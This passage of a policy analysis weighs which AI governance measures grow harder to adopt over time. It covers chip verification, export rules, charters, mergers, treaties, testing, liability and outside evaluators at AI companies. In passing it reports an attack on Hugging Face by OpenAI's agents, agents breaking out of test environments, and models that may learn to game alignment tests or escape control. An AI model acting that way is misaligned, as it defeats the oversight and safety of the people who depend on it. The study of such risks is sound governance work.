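| 3.3-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 30% | 9.2% | 2.8% |

The effect of delay then depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose chips with the feature could start shipping at the start of 2028, and a government is considering delaying them until the start of 2029.

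- **Danger at the end of 2027.** The delay makes no difference, because no chip has the feature under either plan.
- **Danger at the end of 2029.** Older chips are 9 percent of the stock if the government acts promptly and 30 percent if it waits.
- **Danger at the end of 2035.** Older chips are less than 0.03 percent of the stock under both plans.

A year's delay in shipping verified chips matters only if the danger comes after the first of them ship and before newer chips far outnumber the old ones, a period of roughly three or four years. New hardware is unlikely to help much if dangerous AI arrives in 2027, but there is time to design it well if the danger comes in the late 2030s.

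The calculation leaves out two things that make delay worse. First, it measures the share of chips that are unverified, but their number also matters. Peter Barnett notes that even when most chips are easy to track, the rest may be enough for a large secret training run. Each year of delay multiplies the number of unverified chips by 3.3, and better algorithms let each chip do more. He cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. Second, the calculation assumes that every new chip has the feature. If a tenth of new chips came from makers outside the scheme, such as Huawei in China, the unverified share would never fall below a tenth.

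Delay also matters less because chips usually wear out within a few years, so the old stock shrinks as well as being diluted. Some features also don't need new hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a software update could add location checks to chips already in use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could add some features to existing chips if they had brief physical access. Owners of smuggled chips will not cooperate, though.

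Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which also applied only to new lines, is the nearest precedent, but the comparison fails because railway track lasts for decades and Britain's network did not triple every year.

Congress may soon require basic security mechanisms on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that senators are considering for the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the department could choose periodic inspections from a list of about four options, and that a smuggler who knows the date can move the chips first. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who sponsored the bill said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told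 him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The best case against rushing to require location checks on AI chips comes from researchers who favour them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that the checks would generate leads for investigators at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost, and that their weaknesses have had too little attention. It advises letting companies try different methods before the government mandates one. Rushing would be riskier still for features etched into the chip. Intel's secure enclaves suffered repeated security failures,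 and if researchers break the cryptography in a chip, the only fix is a new chip. If a government mandated a flawed feature, it would end up in millions of chips, and the government might later rely on records that an adversary could forge.

### The remote-access rule

In November 2026 the US government extended its control over chips without changing any hardware. American rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country, such as in a Malaysian data centre. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the House had passed a bill to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then used its existing powers to issue a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

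Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several small sites. The rule also covers chips that change use after export and gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to get a licence.

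The rule on renting chips can reach those that companies sold years ago, which a new hardware feature cannot. It came four years after the first chip controls, so the option was still open, but the delay was costly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarizes the research firm's estimate that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. Most of those contracts would not have existed if the first controls had covered renting.

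The rule is a weaker check than a verified chip because it depends on what exporters and data centres know about their customers, and it does not show what anyone uses the chips for. It also can't control chips already inside China, which SemiAnalysis thinks include restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Chinese developers may respond by training at home and using foreign data centres only to run their models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that developers will find a way around any single point of control.

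The same rule shows the harm haste can do. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days to license chip exports worldwide. Industry and allied governments protested, and within four months the next administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. For the next year and a half, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not tell which of its provisions still applied. The new rule also took effect before the public could comment, although BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise it.

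### Company charters and share listings

A company's charter determines who elects its directors and what goals they must pursue. Safety advocates care about this because directors can stop a release the day they learn of a danger, while a regulator may take months.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the change in court, used that power to obtain conditions. Under those conditions, a safety committee of the foundation can halt a release, and the company's directors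 must consider only the mission on safety questions.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the right to elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. But in 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

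A share listing makes such terms harder to change in either direction. Under Delaware law an amendment needs the approval of the directors and of a majority of the shares, and usually a separate vote by any class of shares whose special rights it would weaken. Before a listing, a few large investors can agree to a change. Afterwards the company must put it to thousands of shareholders, who bought at a price that reflected the old terms. Google and Meta went public with extra votes for their founders' shares, and outside investors have tried for years without success to end the arrangement. If Anthropic doesn't clarify the trust's powers before its planned listing, they may well remain vague.

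Delay makes change harder but does not rule it out, because legislators can override a charter. In 1819 the Supreme Court decided in the *Dartmouth College* case that a charter was a contract that New Hampshire could not rewrite. States responded by reserving the right to amend later charters, and Delaware's company law still does so. This early reserved power is a good precedent for AI, except that companies can now leave. Tesla and SpaceX both moved their legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and a state that depends on company fees will hesitate to impose strict terms. Congress would not face this problem, because federal law applies in every state. Its 1935 law on utility holding companies overrode complicated voting structures that investors had spent two decades building.

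The evidence that a good charter makes a company safer is thin. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had every legal right it needed but could not run the company without its staff. Advocates who rush to settle control rights before a company goes public may lock in a structure that fails in the same way, or one that protects a small group of trustees who later make bad decisions.

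### Mergers and cross-investments

American law bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and since 1976 companies have had to notify the government of large deals and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Congress added the waiting period because undoing a completed merger took so long. El Paso Natural Gas bought a competing pipeline company in 1957, and the government sued that year. In 1964 the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to sell the company, but the separation was not complete until 1974.

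A more recent case can support either side. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, and the Federal Trade Commission let the deal through. The commission sued to undo it in 2020, but in November 2025 a judge ruled against the commission, finding that Facebook's owner, Meta, now competed with TikTok and YouTube and no longer held a monopoly. People who favour early review can take this as evidence that a remedy can become unavailable while officials wait. But if the judge was right about the market, waiting also showed that the remedy was unnecessary.

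AI deals often fall outside merger review. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million to license the models of Inflection, a start-up, and hired most of its staff. British officials decided that this counted as a merger and approved it. In 2025 they decided that Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. A government that wanted to review such deals would have to require companies to report minority investments, exclusive cloud contracts and mass hirings.

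Delay makes deals between AI companies harder to undo, and how much harder depends on the type of deal. The Northern Securities case of 1904 is a good comparison for cross-investments. That company only held shares in two railways, which still ran separately, so a court could undo the combination after three years by returning the shares. Amazon could likewise sell its stake in Anthropic. A full merger of two AI laboratories would be more like El Paso's pipeline acquisition, with the added difficulty that a judge can order a company to sell a pipeline but can't order researchers to go back to their old employer.

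Early intervention can also do harm. A developer that cannot raise billions from a large technology company may drop out of the race, leaving fewer competitors. Jonathan Barnett's objection that regulators would be punishing harm that has not happened applies here too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A strict rule against combinations could reduce safety by blocking such an arrangement.

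Requiring notice avoids most of these problems, because a deal that officials know about can go ahead while they keep the option to challenge it. The requirement would also be easy to repeal.

### Agreements between countries

A treaty could ease a government's fear that strict rules at home will help foreign rivals, but only if each country can check that the others comply. In the plan that Peter Barnett considers, governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They also restrict research that would make the limit useless. Inspectors from other countries verify all of this.

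The main harm from delay is lost preparation. Inspectors could visit data centres now, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that secure identities for chips need one to three years of work and tamper-proof chips one to five years. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes simpler methods for export controls that could be in place in about a year. A government can begin this work before any rival agrees to negotiate.

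Nuclear test bans offer the best precedent for developing verification early. In 1976 an international group of scientists began designing a network of seismic stations to detect underground explosions, although no full ban was in prospect. They ran trials in the 1980s and 1990s, and when the politics changed, governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in under three years and opened it for signature in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force. The precedent also fits AI imperfectly, because seismic stations can detect an explosion from another continent, while a data center hosting a secret training run can look like any other.

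Peter Barnett argues that once a country has trained a dangerous model, it may be impossible to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch every cluster able to run the model, which could be as small as a few chips in an office.

Delay also changes the terms on which countries can bargain. In a hypothetical case, two countries race for a prize worth 100, and the race has a 20 percent chance of ruining it for both. If each is equally likely to win, racing is worth 40 to each, and both gain from any deal that gives each more than 40. If one country pulls ahead and has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 64 to the leader and 16 to the other. Avoiding the race would still leave them 20 more to divide, so both can gain from a deal, but the leader now needs more than 64 to accept. Agreement is hard because a country that expects to fall behind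 will doubt that the leader will honour an equal split later, and a country that expects to pull ahead will want to wait for better terms.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the sequel to MacAskill's essay on persistent path dependence, is more hopeful. It argues that the leader should want to share, because a certain 80 percent of a very large gain is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. It also notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan will have strong bargaining power early on, because they make essential parts of the chip supply chain and nobody can replace their factories quickly. That power could fade once other countries have built their own factories.

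A hasty treaty could fix the wrong rule. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a computing limit that blocks a model today will allow an equally capable one three years later, because training it will take only a twenty-seventh of the computing. At ten times a year, it would take a thousandth. Governments that had used up their goodwill agreeing on the limit might find it hard to reopen the talks. Forethought proposes an agreement that expires unless its members renew it. Intelsat, the international satellite network, started in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began after five years, and it took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

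### How strong the evidence is

The list below ranks interventions by how strong the evidence is that delay makes them harder, not by how much good the interventions would do.

| Rank | Measure | Main cost of delay | Weakest point in the case for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on open-weight models | The option closes for each model published | Similar models may appear elsewhere within months |
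| 2 | Merger and investment review | Harder to undo | Early blocks may starve competitors of money |
| 3 | Verification features in chips | Unverified chips accumulate | It matters only if danger comes within a few years of the start |
| 4 | Verified international agreements | Lost preparation time | Rivals may never agree |
| 5 | Company charters | Harder to change | Little sign that charters hold under pressure |

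Open-weight release comes first because nobody disputes that copies are permanent, although people dispute whether a given release is harmful. Merger review rests on decades of court cases. The chip calculation is simple and Epoch AI has good data for it, but the conclusion depends on when the danger arrives, which nobody knows. The evidence on agreements is mostly experts' estimates of development time, plus a few treaties on other technologies. Charters come last because OpenAI's charter changed twice in ten years, which suggests that early choices about control were not very binding, at least before a public listing.

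## AI safety interventions that stay available

Governments can adopt many AI safety measures long after the industry has concentrated, because these measures govern what companies do next and don't require recalling a published model or undoing a merger. But courts, legislatures and the government's own dependence on the companies could still block some of them.

### Reporting, testing and standards

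An incident-reporting law requires AI developers to tell a public body about incidents such as an agent breaking out of its test environment or someone stealing a model's weights. California, New York and the EU already require some such reports. Congress imposed a similar duty on American railways about seventy years after the first lines opened, requiring companies to report accidents every month from 1901. In 1910 it let the Interstate Commerce Commission investigate them. It also barred injured people from using the reports in lawsuits, which gave companies less reason to hide things. Apart from decades of missing accident data, the late start did little harm.

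A federal law that overrides state law could close this option to the states. So could the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech. A duty to report plain facts, such as the time and cause of an accident, is more likely to survive a court challenge than a duty to report opinions.

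Mandatory testing would go further by barring developers from releasing a new frontier model until a public tester had approved it or a deadline had passed. American drug law shows that a government can add such a test late. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it also required proof that drugs worked, including those approved since 1938. Officials took about twenty years to review some 3,400 existing products and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. A late testing law for AI would cover far fewer products, but it could not withdraw open-weight models that people had already copied.

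Testing a model just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the attack happened much earlier in development. A testing law would therefore have to apply from a model's first use inside the company. It would also need testers who do not depend on the company for their expertise.

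Technical standards turn a general duty, such as keeping a model under control, into something an inspector can check. American grid operators followed voluntary standards for nearly forty years before Congress made them binding. A late standard for AI would be fairly easy to introduce because developers replace their models so often. It is harder to know what the standard should require. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned in training to game them. A standard written today could lock in the wrong test, as Canada's early law locked in the wrong track gauge. But waiting helps only if companies release the evidence outsiders need to develop a better test. Companies that keep the evidence to themselves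 would end up writing the standard.

### Liability and access

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes. An AI statute could presume that a developer was at fault if it had ignored its own published safety plan, or require developers to carry insurance. Congress gave American railway workers a stronger right to sue their employers in 1906, when a few groups of investors already controlled most of the track. The Supreme Court struck the law down in January 1908 because it also covered workers outside interstate commerce. Within four months, Congress passed a narrower version that is still in force. The delay harmed workers injured before 1908, who could not use the new law.

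Courts could close off part of the liability option by treating a chatbot's words as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to do so at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. Liability is also weak against the largest risks, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Access rules make a company that controls a scarce input, such as cloud computing or a leading model, sell it to competitors on fair terms. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. A non-discrimination rule would have required Anthropic to justify that decision to a regulator. The rule would need an exception for customers who try to misuse a model, but a company could use that exception as an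 excuse to shut out a rival.

MCI's entry into long-distance telephone service shows that regulators can open a network to competitors after decades of monopoly, though it took years of hearings and lawsuits. The Supreme Court has since made general antitrust law less useful for this. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it held that a telephone company's failure to help competitors as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required did not by itself violate the Sherman Act. Competitors seeking access to an AI company's systems would probably need a new statute, which Congress can still pass.

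### Break-ups and public ownership

A structural remedy could separate a cloud company from its AI models, or split a developer into competing firms that each keep a copy of the models. The break-ups of the electricity holding companies and AT&T show that governments can order such remedies decades late, but judges can refuse them. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He was cautious partly because AI products had begun to compete with Google.

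Governments may also hesitate to break up companies they rely on, as the Defense Department did when it objected to the 1949 antitrust case against AT&T. In the summer of 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its objection to breaking up any one of these companies will grow stronger as the armed forces build more around that company's models.

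Public ownership has a recent precedent in the United States, where the Trump administration took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had already promised. Setting a price for an AI developer would be difficult. Britain's 1844 formula for railways, 25 times annual profits, would value a developer that loses money at nothing, while investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. Britain's 1912 formula for telephones, the value of the equipment, would suit a developer no better. The US Constitution guarantees owners fair compensation, so a late purchase would be possible but probably very expensive.

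### When a late rule is too late

Even if all of these options stay open, they might not prevent a disaster. Parliament passed its brake law eleven weeks after the Armagh crash, and American grid rules became binding nearly four years after the 2003 blackout. Both protected later passengers and customers. If an AI system escaped human control and copied itself widely, or helped someone release an engineered virus, there might be little left for a later law to protect.

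Suppose that one in twenty serious AI accidents would be irreversible, and that a safety rule would prevent serious accidents but legislators will pass it only after the first one. Waiting then carries a 5 percent chance of an irreversible accident. If accidents are rare, the risk comes later but is no smaller, unless something else improves in the meantime, such as research on controlling AI. If legislators need three accidents before they act, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

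The calculation assumes that the rule works and that each accident carries the same risk. More capable models would probably make later accidents more dangerous, in which case waiting for three would be worse than calculated. However, the attack on Hugging Face was reversible, and legislators can learn from it without waiting for another.

### What late adopters had ready

The governments that acted quickly after a disaster had done most of the work beforehand. A bill to strengthen American drug law had been before Congress since 1933, four years before the poisonous medicine appeared. Britain's railway inspectors had decided which equipment to require years before Parliament acted in 1889.

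An existing legal power can even prevent a disaster. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, used the 1938 law to keep asking for evidence that the drug was safe. The application was still pending when European doctors discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew it.

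Drafts of AI rules already exist, including the vetoed California bill and the federal proposal for audits twice a year. Legal powers are stronger in the EU than in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, but that power may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. American agencies also have less room to stretch old laws than they did when the telephone monopoly opened up, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

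Inspectors are the weakest part, since Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models mostly because companies let them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since 2026, private contracts have provided some of the missing inspection. In February and March, the nonprofit METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies had to approve any disclosure of non-public information and could withdraw from the pilot without public notice. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators much broader access, similar to an employee's.

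Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic opened its systems to six METR evaluators in October and cannot veto their findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic itself pays Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

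A METR assessment that began before the September promises shows what such access can produce. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers, although it could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged Anthropic's models to be improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

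METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company announced that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could speed up the race that evaluators are supposed to help control. But it doesn't explain why a public authority should not see the evidence in confidence, when a bank could not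 withhold such evidence from its supervisor. When the chair of the House of Commons business committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

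| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing since October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can hold back | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
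| What evaluators can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because the Hugging Face attack happened during development. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which can halt a release. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

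NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports other criticisms. No assessor can read the company's internal chat system. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

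Either company could end its arrangement without breaking a law. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that an accountant with METR's social ties to AI company staff would be disqualified from auditing those companies. Publicity gives the companies some reason to keep their promises, but it may have the least influence in a crisis, when inspection is most important. The arrangements also depend on helpful insiders. One of three safety employees OpenAI fired in the autumn had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

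Legislators could make this access permanent by giving evaluators a legal right of entry and paying them through a levy on developers. Evaluators would send their full findings to an official bound by secrecy. Experience gained during the years of access by contract would carry over, as the voluntary grid standards did. Transluce plans to document how its conditions compare with AEF-1, a published standard for evaluators that legislators could use as a starting point.

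### Reserved powers, triggers and expiry clauses

Legislators could pass a law now that gives a regulator a reserved power to suspend the training or internal use of a model while inspectors examine it. The regulator would use the power only if it found a specified danger. California's SB 53 already includes a modest version of this approach, since it provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, only if legislators later fund it.

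Britain gave itself the right to buy railways in 1844, but it needed another vote in Parliament to use that right and never did. The main objection to reserved powers is that a power that needs another vote saves little time. Britain's purchase of a private telephone company's network worked better because the company's licence ended on a fixed date. A regulator could similarly issue temporary licences to run the most capable AI models, so that a company would lose its permission unless the regulator renewed it. But licences can also protect existing companies from newcomers.

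Reserved powers might also deter investment, as the 21-year purchase rule did in British electricity. The risk should be smaller for AI equipment, because chips wear out quickly. If chips last three years, a right of public purchase that opens in ten years would not affect the return on chips bought in the first seven. It could still discourage spending on research, whose value lasts longer and is harder to price. A power to halt a model without notice would worry investors more, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Published grounds for using it and a quick appeal to a court would reduce both problems.

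A trigger-based rule takes effect when a measurement crosses a set threshold, so legislators can agree on it without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can change that number without a new act of parliament. A rule based on what AI does would track danger more closely but is harder to apply. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

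Suppose a law imposed new duties once a company's models were improving at twice their earlier rate. Brinsa reports that METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. On this evidence, the duties would have begun if the company had to prove that the rate was below two, but not if the regulator had to prove that it was above two.

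Measurement also takes time. METR published its judgement of the July models 113 days later. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which implies growth of about 60 percent over those 113 days. If measuring and enforcing together took eleven months, that length would double twice, so the line would have to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level.

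An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, which limits the harm from an early mistake. The clause can fail when legislators keep renewing a rule meant to be temporary, or when a rule they meant to keep lapses. In 1957 Congress introduced a ten-year cap on the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, to help the young industry get started. It has renewed the arrangement repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until 2065. The law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed by accident in the autumn of 2025, when Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and Congress restored it about six weeks later.

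Expiry dates suit measures that could do lasting harm if they were wrong, such as an antitrust exemption for AI companies that agree to slow down. They work badly for inspection and reporting, because trained staff would leave during a lapse and the records would have gaps. Legislators could prevent accidental lapses by keeping a rule in force after its expiry date until they vote on it.
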